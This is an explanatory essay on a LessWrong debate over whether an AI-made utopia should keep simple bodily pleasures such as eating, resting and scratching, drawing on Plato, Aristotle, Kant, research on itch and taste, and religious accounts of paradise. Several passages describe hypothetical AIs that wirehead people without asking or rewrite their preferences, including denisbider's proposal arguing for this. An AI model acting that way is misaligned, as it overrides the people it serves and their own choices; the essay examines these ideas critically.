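# Should a Future Utopia Keep Simple Bodily Pleasures, and Does Keeping Them Limit the Freedom to Change Oneself?

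## What was asked for, and how did the question arise?

Simple bodily pleasures are enjoyments such as eating, resting when tired or scratching an itch, which require no growing skill or challenge. Whether a very good future should keep them is a question in the philosophy of utopia and human enhancement. It arises because sufficiently advanced technology could give people almost any life they chose, and could also change the bodies and brains that these pleasures depend on. A member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, writing as MrMind, turned the question into a formal request.

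MrMind asked that certain activities remain available to him in any utopia that a powerful AI might bring about. He listed sex, eating and drinking, the relief of having emptied his bowels, dancing, physical activity such as running or wood-carving, the "rapture" he felt in a safe ancestral environment, laughter in company, talk in a small like-minded group, pop, metal and rap music, resting when tired, and scratching an itch. He called the list incomplete and promised more. He was answering a series of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, completed in January 2009, so he wrote some time after that.

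MrMind wanted these things at "any" point in his "future cone". The phrase comes from physics, where an event's future light cone contains everything the event can still affect. Applied to a person, it means every time and place his life could reach, so an assurance that lapsed after a thousand years would not satisfy him. He would consider any future that deprived him of these pleasures a dystopia, provided someone was still around who cared about them. He did not say whether he had to be among those who still cared, which left open whether he would have any complaint if he lost both the pleasures and the wish for them.

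The items on the list differ in kind. Laughter and conversation are more social than bodily, and wood-carving, unlike scratching, is a skill a person can keep improving for a lifetime. One commenter asked whether MrMind wanted at least one of the items or all of them, and MrMind's wording allows either reading. Eating, resting and scratching are the awkward cases, because each usually relieves some lack or discomfort, and most people would welcome a future without that discomfort.

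### Why he called them "natural wireheadings"

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the forum term "wireheading" to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward center of its brain. LessWrong's reference entry *Wireheading* defines the term narrowly as the artificial stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure, usually with an electrical current. Its wider definition covers any method that maximizes a good feeling directly while failing to deliver what people value, and its examples include heroin, cigarettes and gambling. The entry also notes that reward and pleasure may be separate, so a person with a wire in the brain might badly want to continue without being happy.

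MrMind never defined "natural wireheading" beyond saying that these activities do not rest on challenges of increasing complexity. He was most likely describing them as his opponents would see them. To someone who thinks that good fun comes from harder and harder problems, scratching an itch looks like a short cut, because a simple action brings an immediate reward and even a hundred repetitions teach nothing. It is "natural" because evolution created the link between the action and the reward.

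The wirehead label fits MrMind badly in one respect. A wirehead wants the feeling and does not mind what causes it, but MrMind said he valued the activities as well as the pleasure they gave. He objected to a proposal to keep the feelings but attach them to new causes, so that looking up a fact would feel like scratching an itch. By the forum's own definitions, that makes him close to the opposite of a wirehead, so readers who go by the title phrase alone will misunderstand what he wanted.

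### What he feared

MrMind addressed his request to the forum's members, whom he thought most likely to produce a friendly AI. "Friendly AI" is an older term for a very powerful AI that reliably acts for people's good, now usually called "aligned AI". His argument assumes only that somebody will build one, whether or not they belong to the forum, and that the builders' tastes might influence the result.

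The tastes he had in mind were those of fun theory, Yudkowsky's account of what would make life in a very good future worth living. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* defines it as the study of how to design for fun in a future society, including questions such as whether people will ever run out of fun. The theory was motivated partly by the complaint, made by George Orwell and others, that nobody would want to live in the utopias that authors describe, and partly by the worry that people with greatly enhanced minds would exhaust every challenge and be bored for eternity. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 essays, and titles such as "High Challenge", "Complex Novelty" and "In Praise of Boredom" suggest an emphasis on challenge and novelty, although one essay is called "Sensual Experience". MrMind thought the theory "dangerously narrow" and believed that this could have catastrophic consequences.

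A theory of fun could do damage if the builders of a powerful AI sincerely believed it described what is good for people and made it the AI's goal. The AI would arrange the world to score well on that goal and would not protect anything the builders had left out, however much somebody loved it. The forum's stock example was an AI with the naive goal of increasing human happiness, which might wirehead everyone, possibly without asking, because that would be the easiest way to succeed. MrMind saw the same danger in a goal that most of his readers found more attractive. If its builders had equated a good life with an increasingly complex one, an AI might treat an afternoon of eating and dozing as a defect to correct.

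The forum already had a principle that should have supported MrMind. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes complexity of value as the thesis that the things people care about do not reduce to one simple rule or a few. That thesis concerns how many separate things matter. It does not imply that each of them must be complicated, or that a life gets better as it becomes more intricate. MrMind's own list illustrates the difference, since it has eleven entries, most of them simple, and no obvious formula would generate them all. When he told the forum's members that they were "in love with complexity", he was accusing them of sliding from the thesis to those further claims. Whether they had done so has to be judged from the essays themselves.

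The idea that a benevolent machine might overrule people about their own enjoyment had also come up before. In January 2010 a forum member called denisbider argued in *Welcome to Heaven* that a friendly AI should put everyone into a state of permanent bliss. If people did not want this, the AI could modify their preferences until they did. Denisbider's ideal was uniform bliss, while MrMind feared uniform complexity. These futures would feel very different to live in, but both would take away people's power to go on wanting what they want now.

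A forum member called muflax objected that MrMind had no reason to ask, because a friendly AI would by definition respect his preferences and an unfriendly one would ignore him. MrMind answered that he was warning the AI's possible designers, not petitioning the AI. He granted that a friendly AI would respect his wishes, but he doubted that these particular people, with their enthusiasm for complexity, would build one that was friendly in that sense. This seems a fair reply. Defining a friendly AI does not ensure that anyone will build one, and people who share a taste will find it hard to notice that they have wrongly assumed everyone else shares it too.

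MrMind's personal reasons were separate from this warning. He was concerned about "identity and futility", because he thought a grander existence would make his current pleasures meaningless. He did not feel drawn to ever more fun and would be content to stay at his present level of happiness forever. When asked whether he worried that grander pleasures would spoil the small ones and leave him with less enjoyment overall, he said no, because happiness would be easy to come by in a good enough future.

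### The reply

The most direct answer came from a member called ata, who made two independent claims in a couple of sentences. Keeping them separate makes the debate much easier to follow.

The first was about what a utopia has to include. Ata wrote that any AI-made utopia worth the name would have to allow safe self-modification and the right to choose one's own fun, so MrMind had little to worry about. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own body, brain, abilities or desires. People already do this slowly, as when a smoker works to lose the craving for cigarettes or a newcomer to coffee drinks it until it tastes good. People on the forum had much faster and deeper changes in mind. A person might redesign the body so that it never needed food, or remove a desire that seemed bad on reflection, such as bloodlust, the example in the forum's entry on fun theory. If people control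 such changes themselves, MrMind can decline them, keep a body that tires, and lie down when it does. He can presumably also reverse a change he has already accepted. Ata did not say what would make self-modification "safe", though much of this argument depends on it.

Yudkowsky was sympathetic to this claim. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called himself strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of other people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He added that people are happier when they steer their own lives. So someone could hold a demanding theory of fun and still refuse to impose it. This weakens MrMind's suspicion about motives, but it does less to answer his worry about mistakes.

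Ata's second claim was that MrMind probably would not keep wanting all of the old pleasures for very long, because new kinds of fun would be orders of magnitude better than anything he could imagine. Ata supported MrMind's right to scratch as many itches as he liked, indefinitely, but doubted that he would use it.

MrMind replied that he might well go on wanting them, and jokingly asked ata not to encode that skepticism into an AI. As a forecast, ata's second claim is harmless, because MrMind can prove it wrong by continuing to enjoy food. It becomes harmful if a designer saves effort by leaving out an option because hardly anyone is expected to use it. Someone can accept the right and reject the forecast, as MrMind more or less did, or accept the forecast and want the right written down for that very reason.

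### What remained in dispute

Three questions run through the rest of the thread, and a single comment often mixes them. The simplest is whether these pleasures are worth keeping at all. Muflax suspected that MrMind had confused terminal values with instrumental ones. A person holds a terminal value for its own sake and an instrumental value for what it leads to. A commenter on muflax's later post *why no wireheading* gives the taste of good food as an example of a terminal value and money as an example of an instrumental one. Muflax asked whether MrMind would really be sad to lose scratching if he had a mechanical body that never itched but needed some other regular maintenance that felt even better. If not, then scratching was only a means to a feeling. Another member, wedrifid, thought that MrMind understood the distinction and either just had "parochial" terminal values or had misread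 his own mind.

Even if these pleasures are worth keeping for MrMind, other people may want to be rid of them. One commenter was content for MrMind to keep his bowels but did not want to depend on bowels himself. MrMind accepted this and promised that if he ever wrote a friendly AI, he would let other people move their minds into grander, computer-based lives as long as they harmed nobody. The two sides therefore nearly agreed about letting different people choose differently. The harder question is whether keeping these pleasures restricts the same person later in life. MrMind asked for an assurance that they would be available at any point in his future, but his later self might have different desires and want a body that cannot itch. The assurance would then have to give way to that wish or restrict him.

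Whether free choice is enough protection, as ata's first claim implies, depends on whether a guarantee covers the opportunity for a pleasure, the capacity to enjoy it, or the desire for it. For eating, these would be having food, having a body that can taste it and feel hunger, and wanting to eat. A right to choose one's own fun plainly secures the opportunity. Whether it also secures the capacity depends on which changes to the body a person can refuse or undo. Desire is harder to protect, because denisbider's AI could leave every option open and still stop people from eating by altering what they want. Some on the forum trusted the AI's aim to settle this. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One commenter observed that plenty of people enjoy these pleasures, so such an AI would most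 likely preserve them, but MrMind was asking for a firmer assurance.

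## Can the pleasures of eating, resting and scratching survive the end of hunger, fatigue and itch?

According to an old argument, the capacity for these pleasures makes no sense in a body without needs. If so, a guarantee of that capacity is worth little. People enjoy eating because it relieves hunger, resting because it relieves fatigue, and scratching because it relieves an itch. A good enough future would eliminate hunger, fatigue and itching, and therefore the pleasures too, even if food and beds remained. One reader of *Natural wireheadings*, MrMind's request to the forum, made most of this point in a joke: "Nothing worse than a scratching you can't make itch."

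The pleasures of eating, resting and scratching are need-based, meaning that they come from relieving a lack or discomfort. If the argument from need is sound, no AI could give MrMind what he asked for while also keeping him comfortable. But both of the argument's premises are vague. The claim that eating is pleasant "because" it relieves hunger might mean that the pleasure is the relief, in which case ending hunger would leave nothing to enjoy. It might mean that relief is the usual cause of the pleasure, in which case something else might cause it instead. Or it might mean only that hunger makes food taste better. The premise about utopia doesn't specify which kinds of hunger would end. A good future would certainly end starvation, but people might still get hungry before dinner.

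### Plato's leaking jars

In Plato's *Gorgias*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates argues with Callicles, an Athenian who thinks the best life has large appetites and the means to satisfy them. Socrates asks him to imagine two men with jars of wine, honey and milk. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he can forget about them. The other man's jars leak, so he has to refill them day and night or suffer. Callicles prefers the second man's life, because he thinks a man who has had his fill no longer feels any pleasure and lives like a stone. He says a pleasant life consists in the largest possible inflow.

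Socrates points out that a large inflow needs large holes to let it out. He compares the life Callicles wants to that of a plover, a bird believed to drink water and then eject it. Callicles agrees that he means being hungry and eating, being thirsty and drinking, and likewise for all the other desires. Socrates then asks whether a man who itches and can scratch as much as he likes would live happily if he scratched all his life. Callicles complains about the question but says yes.

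Socrates and Callicles both assume the first premise, that the pleasure lasts only as long as the filling does, but they disagree about whether its end is a loss. Callicles would call a world that met every need in advance a world of stones, which is close to what MrMind feared. Socrates's example of the scratcher works well against anyone who equates pleasure with happiness. It is much weaker against MrMind, who wanted to scratch when he itched and had ten other entries on his list. But the example does show that anyone who wants more relief has to accept more of the trouble that comes first.

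Plato returned to scratching in the *Philebus* and treated it more carefully. Socrates describes certain thinkers who deny that pleasures exist and call them "merely refuges from pain". He disagrees, but he thinks their dislike of pleasure has led them to something true, and he borrows their method of studying the most extreme cases. People with a fever feel thirst and cold more sharply than healthy people, and get more pleasure from drinking or growing warm. Socrates concludes that the most intense bodily pleasures occur in disease, though he does not claim that the sick have more pleasures than the well.

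Socrates' example is relieving an itch by scratching, which his companion Protarchus calls "a mixed evil". A person warming up after being out in the cold feels pain and pleasure at once, and a person who scratches a deep inflammation soothes the surface while the burning continues underneath. Erginel, in *Plato on Pleasures Mixed with Pains*, traces this to what he calls Plato's restoration model, on which pleasure is possible only while the body or soul is returning to its proper state. The return takes time, and something is still missing until it is complete, so pain and pleasure can overlap. Socrates observes that anticipation also mixes the two, since an empty man suffers from his emptiness while enjoying the hope of being filled, as when a hungry person waits for a meal.

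Socrates then describes pleasures that have no pain in them, listing those of colors, simple geometrical forms, pure musical notes, most smells, and learning. In Plato's wording, these are pleasures "the want of which is unfelt and painless", while their satisfaction is felt. This allows for a want that nobody notices. The argument from need does not account for such a want, because it equates ending the discomfort with ending the deficit. A body might run low on something without any unpleasant feeling, and replenishing it might still give pleasure.

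Applying Plato's test to MrMind's list gives some unexpected results. Eating is partly a pure pleasure, because much of the flavor of food is smell, and Plato counts the pleasures of smell as pure. Music is also pure, although Plato had in mind single clear notes, which are quite different from the sound of a metal band. Laughter in company is less pure than it seems, because Socrates argues that people who laugh at their friends' absurdities are mixing pleasure with envy, which is a pain of the soul. Scratching remains the standard example of an impure pleasure.

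### Two events or one?

Aristotle attacked the first premise, that pleasure is replenishment. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argued that replenishment happens to the body, so if pleasure were replenishment, the body would be what feels pleased, and people do not think it is. A person can be pleased during replenishment, but the two are different events. He also argued that people can become pleased quickly, just as they can walk or grow quickly, but they cannot *be* pleased quickly, so pleasure does not seem to be a process like filling a jar. He suspected that the theory came from thinking too much about food, where hunger does come first. The pleasures of learning, smells, many sights and sounds, memories and hopes require no earlier pain, and he asked what lack they could be making good.

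*Aristotle on pleasure and energeia* (2020) explains how the two events fit together in cases such as drinking. The body takes up water, a nutritive process that nobody is conscious of. At the same time, a conscious activity occurs in a different part of the animal, and the drinker enjoys this activity. On that reading, a designer could at least try to separate the two, so that someone whose body kept itself hydrated might still enjoy a glass of water.

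Even if relief from hunger and the pleasure of eating are separate events, the pleasure may still depend on the relief, as hearing a bell ring depends on someone striking it. Aristotle's examples show that some pleasures need no prior lack, but he granted that in eating the lack comes first. He therefore refutes the claim that the pleasure of eating is nothing but relief, but not the claim that it depends on relief, which only evidence about bodies can settle.

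Aristotle also wrote in Book VII that bodily pleasures seem the most worth choosing because they expel pain, and that people in excessive pain pursue excessive pleasure as a cure. If this is right, the member called ata may have been correct to predict that MrMind would lose interest in his old pleasures, but for a reason ata did not give. People who are never in pain might care less about eating and lying down even if they haven't found anything better.

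### Kant on rest

Kant thought more highly of relief than either of them. Formosa, in *Kant on the Highest Moral-Physical Good*, quotes his claim in the *Anthropology* that the greatest enjoyment of the senses with no loathing mixed into it is resting after work while healthy. Re, in *The Art of Work in Kant's Critique of Judgment*, quotes a related passage in which Kant explains that rest becomes "a tangible pleasure" because work is arduous, disagreeable in itself and pleasing only through success. Elsewhere in the *Anthropology*, Kant extended this to every enjoyment, writing that pain must always come first and that no enjoyment can immediately follow another.

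Kant's general claim looks false. A person who has just finished a good meal can laugh at a joke without suffering in between, and Aristotle's smells and memories are also counterexamples. But Kant seems to be right about rest. Someone who has spent the morning on a sofa is comfortable, but does not feel the same pleasure as someone who sits down after carrying furniture all morning. The condition about health also matters, because an illness can leave people tired all day and give them hardly any pleasure in lying down.

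In these passages Kant conflates the unpleasantness of work with the tiredness it causes, though a good future could separate them. Re's main argument is that Kant himself described a better kind of work in the *Critique of Judgment*, work that is free and expressive like art and that people enjoy for its own sake. A wood-carver who loves carving still ends the day with aching arms. The pleasure of rest would therefore survive the end of compulsory labor as long as bodies still tired, but a body that never tired would lack that pleasure however hard it worked.

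Kant also described a highest physical good for the human species, a state of perpetual peace, which Formosa presents as a collective rest after the long labors of history. This raises a difficulty for utopias in general, because the generation that did the labor would presumably enjoy the rest, but later generations would have nothing to rest from.

### How bodily state changes a taste

*Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971) summarizes the physiologist Michel Cabanac's classic work on how far pleasure depends on need. In his temperature experiments, people sat in a bath that made them too hot or too cold and dipped one hand into water of various temperatures. They found cold water on the hand pleasant and hot water unpleasant when they were overheated, and the reverse when they were chilled. Since the water and the hand were the same, the difference had to come from the state of the rest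 of the body.

Cabanac found something similar with sweetness. People who had been fasting enjoyed a sugar solution but found it unpleasant after taking in glucose. Those who repeatedly tasted the solution but spat it out continued to like it, so repetition did not cause the change. Cabanac called the effect alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". He also distinguished pleasure, which he thought occurred only while the body was correcting a disturbance, from comfort, which can last indefinitely but is close to indifference.

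This strongly supports the argument from need in the case of warmth. A person whose temperature never strays will seldom feel the delight of a hot bath on a cold day. The support is weaker than it seems in the case of food, because the sugar became unpleasant when people had had enough, and people can stop being hungry before they have had enough. Most people can enjoy a biscuit in mid-afternoon with little or no hunger. A person whose redesigned body never ran short of energy might always feel full, and would then find food disgusting. Or the body might never signal fullness, and food might then taste good at any hour. The argument from need depends on the unstated assumption that the body would be of the first kind.

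Experiments on sensory-specific satiety give a further reason to doubt that the pleasure of eating depends entirely on hunger. Sensory-specific satiety is the tendency to tire of the particular food one is eating faster than of food in general. In the 1981 study that established this in humans, by Barbara Rolls, Edmund Rolls and colleagues, people rated how much they liked the taste of several foods, ate one of them for lunch, and then rated them all again. Their liking fell more for the food they had eaten than for the others. If the enjoyment of food only tracked the body's shortage of energy, it should fall equally for all energy-rich foods. Some of the pleasure must therefore depend on the food's taste, smell and texture, and a change of dish can restore that part without a return to hunger.

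This suggests that the pleasure of eating has several sources, and that a body without hunger would lose one of the larger ones. Company is another source. Formosa reports that Kant considered a good meal in good company the best union of good living and virtue, and that he thought a long dinner moved from the news of the day to argument and then to joking. Kant valued company because it added something beyond the physical enjoyment of food, which a person can get just as well by eating alone. Such conversation doesn't require hunger, although people who never got hungry might find fewer occasions to sit down together.

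### Scratching where it does not itch

Scratching looks like the purest case of relief, which makes it useful to measure. In *Brain's Reward Circuits Mediate Itch Relief*, Papoiu and colleagues (2013) made volunteers itch and scanned their brains while the volunteers scratched themselves or an investigator scratched them. The researchers also tested both kinds of scratching on skin that did not itch. In ratings given right after each scan, on a scale from 0 to 10, average itch fell from 7.2 to 3.3 when volunteers scratched themselves and to 3.9 when the investigator scratched them.

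| Average rating of pleasure | With an itch | Without an itch |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching oneself | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Being scratched by the investigator | 3.3 | 1.8 |

An itch clearly makes scratching more pleasant, but people who scratched themselves without one still reported more than three fifths as much pleasure as they did with one. That was slightly more than they reported when someone else scratched a real itch for them. Relief also doesn't explain why scratching an itch oneself is more pleasant than having someone else do it. Scratching oneself reduced the itch only slightly more than being scratched did (3.8 points compared with 3.3), but it was 2.3 points more pleasant. Part of the pleasure seems to come from doing the scratching, perhaps because people control the pressure and timing.

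Individual ratings varied widely around these averages. The average of 3.5 had a standard deviation of 2.6, so some volunteers must have got almost no pleasure from scratching skin that did not itch, while others must have enjoyed it considerably. A rating of 3.5 also need not mean exactly five eighths as much pleasure as a rating of 5.6, since nobody knows whether people use such scales evenly. Every volunteer had also presumably been itching and scratching since infancy. A person who had never itched might not have learned to like scratching, in which case these ratings would apply to people who gave up itching but would be weak evidence about people born without it.

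Other findings on itch are mixed. *Advances in understanding itching and scratching*, a 2016 review, describes an experiment with cowhage, a plant whose fine hairs make the skin itch. The back and the ankle itched more than the forearm, and scratching them gave more relief and more pleasure, as one would expect from the *Philebus*. The experiment is evidently the one by bin Saif and colleagues, who also found that at the ankle the pleasure stayed high while the itch was already fading. Brain scans do not separate the two sources of pleasure. The same review reports that several reward areas became active when people scratched their own itches, and that this activity correlated with pleasure, relief, or both.

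*Glutamate acts as a key neurotransmitter for itch*, a 2023 review, suggests that scratching is pleasant both because it ends the itch and because it releases serotonin. If the serotonin release depends more on the scratching than on the itch, that part of the pleasure could survive the end of itching. The review also notes that scratching damages the skin and lets infection in. Better skin could prevent this without reducing the pleasure, and MrMind gave no sign of opposing that sort of improvement.

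So the first premise fails as a general rule. Need increases all of these pleasures, but a substantial part of the pleasure of eating and scratching seems to remain without it. The premise looks closest to true for rest, where the support for it is mainly Kant's observation and what most people can confirm after a long walk.

### Liking food and wanting it

Hunger makes food taste better, but it also makes people seek food, an effect that the argument from need leaves out. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have shown that these two effects depend on partly separate brain processes, which they call "liking" and "wanting". Liking is the pleasure of having something, while wanting is the motivation to get it and depends heavily on the chemical messenger dopamine.

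Researchers can observe liking even in creatures that cannot report it, because rats and human infants both lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. These reactions also show Cabanac's effect in rats. Hungry rats lick their lips at sugar more than full rats do, and rats deprived of salt lick their lips at very strong salt, which normally makes them gape.

Changes in dopamine can affect wanting without affecting liking. People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons, yet they find chocolate milk as pleasant as other people do. In a 2003 study by Peciña and colleagues, mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food but showed no sign of enjoying it more. A new bodily need can also make animals want something they have never liked. Tindell and colleagues reported in 2009 that when rats needed salt for the first time in their lives,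 they showed the brain activity of wanting it at a concentration they had only ever found unpleasant.

An AI could therefore fully preserve MrMind's ability to enjoy food and still, in practice, end his enjoyment of it. If it removed his hunger but left his sense of taste unchanged, he would enjoy any dinner somebody gave him but might seldom think of having one. An observer who saw him gradually stop eating might conclude that ata's forecast had come true and he had moved on to better things, when he had stopped only because nothing reminded him to eat.

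The opposite mistake, a redesign that keeps the urge to eat or scratch but removes the pleasure, would be worse. People would keep scratching without satisfaction, and a designer who checked only whether they still ate and scratched would miss the problem.

### Eating in paradise

Many religious writers promised a life without hunger, so they had to explain what role eating would have in it.

In Book IV, chapter 83 of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Thomas Aquinas concluded that people who had risen from the dead would neither eat nor have sex. He argued that food replaces what the body loses and enables it to grow, and that risen bodies will not need it because they will lose nothing and will already be the right size. He considered the objection that the risen could eat purely for enjoyment, so that their reward would lack no delight. He rejected it because he thought nature attached pleasure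 to eating so that animals would not neglect it. Eating for pleasure alone reverses that order, which he considered a fault in this life and even more out of place in a better one.

That reply resembles the argument from need, but it concedes the main point, that eating without hunger can be pleasant. Aquinas called such eating improper, not unpleasant. His objection has force only for someone who accepts that a pleasure is legitimate if and only if it serves its natural function, and MrMind plainly did not accept that.

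Some eight centuries earlier, Augustine had been less strict. In Book XIII, chapter 22 of *The City of God*, he wrote that the bodies of the righteous would no longer need food and drink but would still be able to eat if they wished. He compared them to the angels in scripture who ate with human hosts, and he pointed out that the risen Christ had eaten with his disciples. This comes closer than Aquinas to what MrMind wanted, but the ability to eat does not by itself guarantee appetite or enjoyment. On Augustine's account, the angels ate to fit in with the people they were visiting, and nothing in the comparison implies that they had an appetite or enjoyed the meal.

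Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, gave the argument from need in nearly its pure form. In the section on repentance in his legal code, the *Mishneh Torah*, he wrote that the world to come has no bodies and therefore no eating, drinking or sex. He warned readers against picturing the reward of the righteous as fine food and beautiful companions. He thought people value these things because the body needs them, and that without a body they serve no purpose. He did believe that the dead would first return to life on earth in bodies that eat and drink, but only temporarily, since he expected them to die again. His second premise is extreme because it removes the body along with its needs. Someone who moved his mind into a computer would be in a comparable position, unless the software gave him a simulated body that could get hungry.

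Al-Ghazali, the Muslim theologian, had defended bodily pleasure a few decades before Maimonides was born. In *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*, he argued against Avicenna and others who held that the happiness of the afterlife is purely intellectual and that scripture describes gardens and food as images for ordinary people. Al-Ghazali agreed that some pleasures are higher than those of the senses, but denied that this was a reason to give up the lower ones. He argued that happiness is more complete with both kinds and that God can provide both, so believers should take the promises literally. MrMind could have used most of this argument against people who love complexity, since admitting that grander pleasures exist does not commit anyone to dropping the simple ones.

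The paradise al-Ghazali was defending is also the most detailed of the four designs. The Qur'an describes people reclining on couches, untouched by fatigue, and promises them the meat of whatever birds they desire, so the desire for food survives there. A well-known saying attributed to Muhammad adds that they eat and drink but never need to relieve themselves, because their food leaves the body as sweat that smells of musk. MrMind would keep the pleasure of eating there but lose the relief of emptying his bowels, and it is doubtful whether lying on a couch would feel like resting.

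### What a designer could do about it

The argument's second premise, that a utopia removes the lack, describes a decision that somebody would have to make. The simplest alternative is to keep mild needs. People would still get hungry before meals, tired by evening and itchy now and then, but hunger would never become starvation and no itch would last for months. This preserves everything on MrMind's list, including the pleasures that the other designs handle badly, such as resting when tired and the relief of having emptied the bowels. However, if the *Philebus* is right about intensity, milder needs give milder pleasures, and nobody would again know what water tastes like after two days without any. People would also still not choose when their needs arise. And hunger is harmless only as long as dinner reliably follows, so whoever preserves the lack takes on a duty to maintain the supply.

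The needs could instead be optional. Augustine's risen could eat if they wished, and people with better-equipped bodies could also choose to be hungry first. People already do something like this when they skip lunch before a feast, or sit in a sauna so that the cold pool will feel good. With a reliable switch, anyone could have every pleasure on the list by turning on the corresponding need, and the commenter who did not want to depend on bowels could leave that need off. The salt-deprived rats suggest a problem. Much of the desire for food comes from hunger itself, so a person who has switched hunger off has little to prompt him to switch it back on. Hardly anybody who felt no itch would turn one on. People might leave such an option unused for centuries, even though they would have enjoyed it every time. A default would help, such as hunger that returns every evening unless the person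 cancels it.

Someone who can end an itch at will has no need to scratch, and scratching may bring less relief once it is no longer the only way to end the itch. People who put themselves through something unpleasant for the sake of the relief usually cannot stop it instantly. A marathon runner who gives up, for example, is still tired. If bodily needs become optional, they may have to switch off slowly for the pleasure of relieving them to be worth having.

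The remaining possibility is to produce the pleasure without the need. In one version, people keep the activities and the designer changes how the body responds, for instance by removing the signal of fullness so that food always tastes good, and by letting the body dispose of what it does not use. Eating would survive this fairly well, keeping its smells, variety and company. Dancing, music and conversation hardly depend on a bodily lack, and laughter depends on one only if Plato was right about envy. People could still run and carve, but without the pleasant tiredness afterward. Sex would probably keep much of its pleasure, though desire builds much as hunger does, and the designer would have to decide what to do about that. Scratching would keep perhaps three fifths of its pleasure for the average person in Papoiu's experiment and almost none for some. It is unclear whether the "rapture"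 MrMind felt in a safe ancestral environment would survive, because it may depend on a sense that other places are dangerous.

Resting when tired and the relief of having emptied the bowels do not survive in that version, because the need is part of each pleasure. A designer could keep something of them without the need only by wireheading in the strict sense, and whether a feeling produced that way is a true substitute is a separate dispute. But a designer need not treat every pleasure on the list the same way. MrMind could keep a body that tires, set his hunger for the evenings, and have an itch only when it suited him, and he would lose very little of what he asked for.

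## Do people value the activity or only the feeling it gives?

A device that produced the feeling of relief without any itch would satisfy MrMind only if the feeling was all he wanted. Muflax thought it was, and suggested that MrMind had confused a means with an end. Muflax gave the example of a mechanical body whose upkeep felt better than scratching.

MrMind replied by imagining that a second AI then offered to replace the mechanical body with a simulation containing a single enormous pleasure, available around the clock. Anyone who had taken the mechanical body only because it felt better would have no reason to refuse. MrMind said he would refuse because he valued the activities as well as the pleasure they gave him.

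Wedrifid did not share MrMind's attachment to emptying his bowels, but defended him against the charge of confusion. MrMind gave some goals far more weight than wedrifid did, and wedrifid called this a coherent set of preferences. Calling such values parochial means that they belong to one kind of creature with one kind of history and that other minds need not share them, which is no objection to holding them. But coherence does not show that someone has described their own values correctly, since a mistaken account can be coherent too.

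If an anesthetic removed all feeling from an arm, hardly anyone would want to scratch it, which suggests that people don't value the movement by itself. But they may want the movement and the feeling together, rather than only the feeling, just as someone may want to laugh and also want there to be a joke. To find out, one has to keep the feeling the same and change what surrounds it, and the members of the forum proposed several ways of doing that.

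### A stronger pleasure of another kind

Someone with Muflax's mechanical body still has a recurring bodily need and still enjoys attending to it. They lose only the act of scratching and the particular feeling it gives.

A hedonist about well-being, who believes that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it, would call this a gain. MixedNuts, another forum member, agreed only in part. MixedNuts already had the pleasure of eating a potato chip and would not give up scratching for a more intense version of it, but would give up scratching for a pleasure that was new, stronger and more complex. On this view, a good life needs many kinds of pleasure, but any one kind can be replaced.

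MrMind thought his simple pleasures were irreplaceable. A desire theorist, who holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, would therefore count the same trade as good for MixedNuts and bad for MrMind. Wedrifid guessed that most people consider some of their traits more central to who they are than others, with warm relationships near the core and details of digestion furthest from it. Wedrifid had no data, but the guess is plausible, since many people would exchange an itch for something nicer and few would exchange a friend for a more amusing stranger.

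The example also assumes that the new body can't have the old pleasure. Someone who could have both would lose nothing, and muflax gave no reason why a civilization able to build such a body could not build one that also itched when its owner wanted it to.

### Virtual food

Ata proposed a closer match, a virtual meal that could reproduce the whole experience of putting food in the mouth, chewing, swallowing and feeling satisfied. After a friendly AI arrived, such meals would be free, unlimited and available in any region or season. Ata saw no reason why most people would bother with physical meals, and added that a simulation could also reproduce emptying the bowels for anyone who missed it.

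Here the person keeps every sensation, in the right order and with the right apparent cause, but there is no food. A hedonist would see no loss. A desire theorist has to ask what the person wanted. MrMind accepted that there was no difference between reality and a perfect simulation, yet he would live in one only if his survival required it, for instance if a burst of gamma rays were approaching the Earth. Presumably he meant that he would not be able to tell the difference. If so, he cared about something he could never check. That may seem odd when the thing is lunch, but people commonly care whether a spouse is faithful, even if they could never find out.

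Ata's proposal covers two arrangements. In one, a physical person lies in a chair while a machine feeds signals to the brain and something else nourishes the body, so the simulated meal does none of the things a meal normally does. In the other, the person's mind runs on a computer and has a simulated body that gets hungry, and simulated food relieves that hunger and keeps the simulated body going. Someone who wants eating to remain connected to hunger and nourishment could accept the second arrangement and reject the first.

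One commenter offered some evidence that people want this kind of connection even in virtual worlds. In Second Life, an online world where users design their own bodies and surroundings, many people used add-on tools that could make a character pregnant after virtual sex. At least one brand advertised realistic odds of conception that varied over a monthly cycle. The commenter inferred that some people might choose food that made them need the toilet even if the default food did not. Another member thought the users' sexual tastes explained the tools better than a general wish to keep bodily inconveniences. That seems likely, and the users could also log off whenever they liked. Still, the example shows that some people will choose to add a bodily inconvenience, and that a simulated one can be enough for their purposes.

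### The experience machine

Philosophers usually approach the same dispute through a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick asked readers whether they would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside they would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so readers would not need to stay out to look after them. In 1989 he asked the question again, this time about plugging in for life.

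Nozick expected people to refuse for three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and sometimes they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. Third, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

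These reasons fit some of MrMind's list much better than the rest. A wood-carver plausibly wants the experience of carving because they want to carve, whereas people seem to want to scratch because of how the itch feels. Scratching also reveals little about anyone's character, and few people expect it to put them in contact with a deeper reality.

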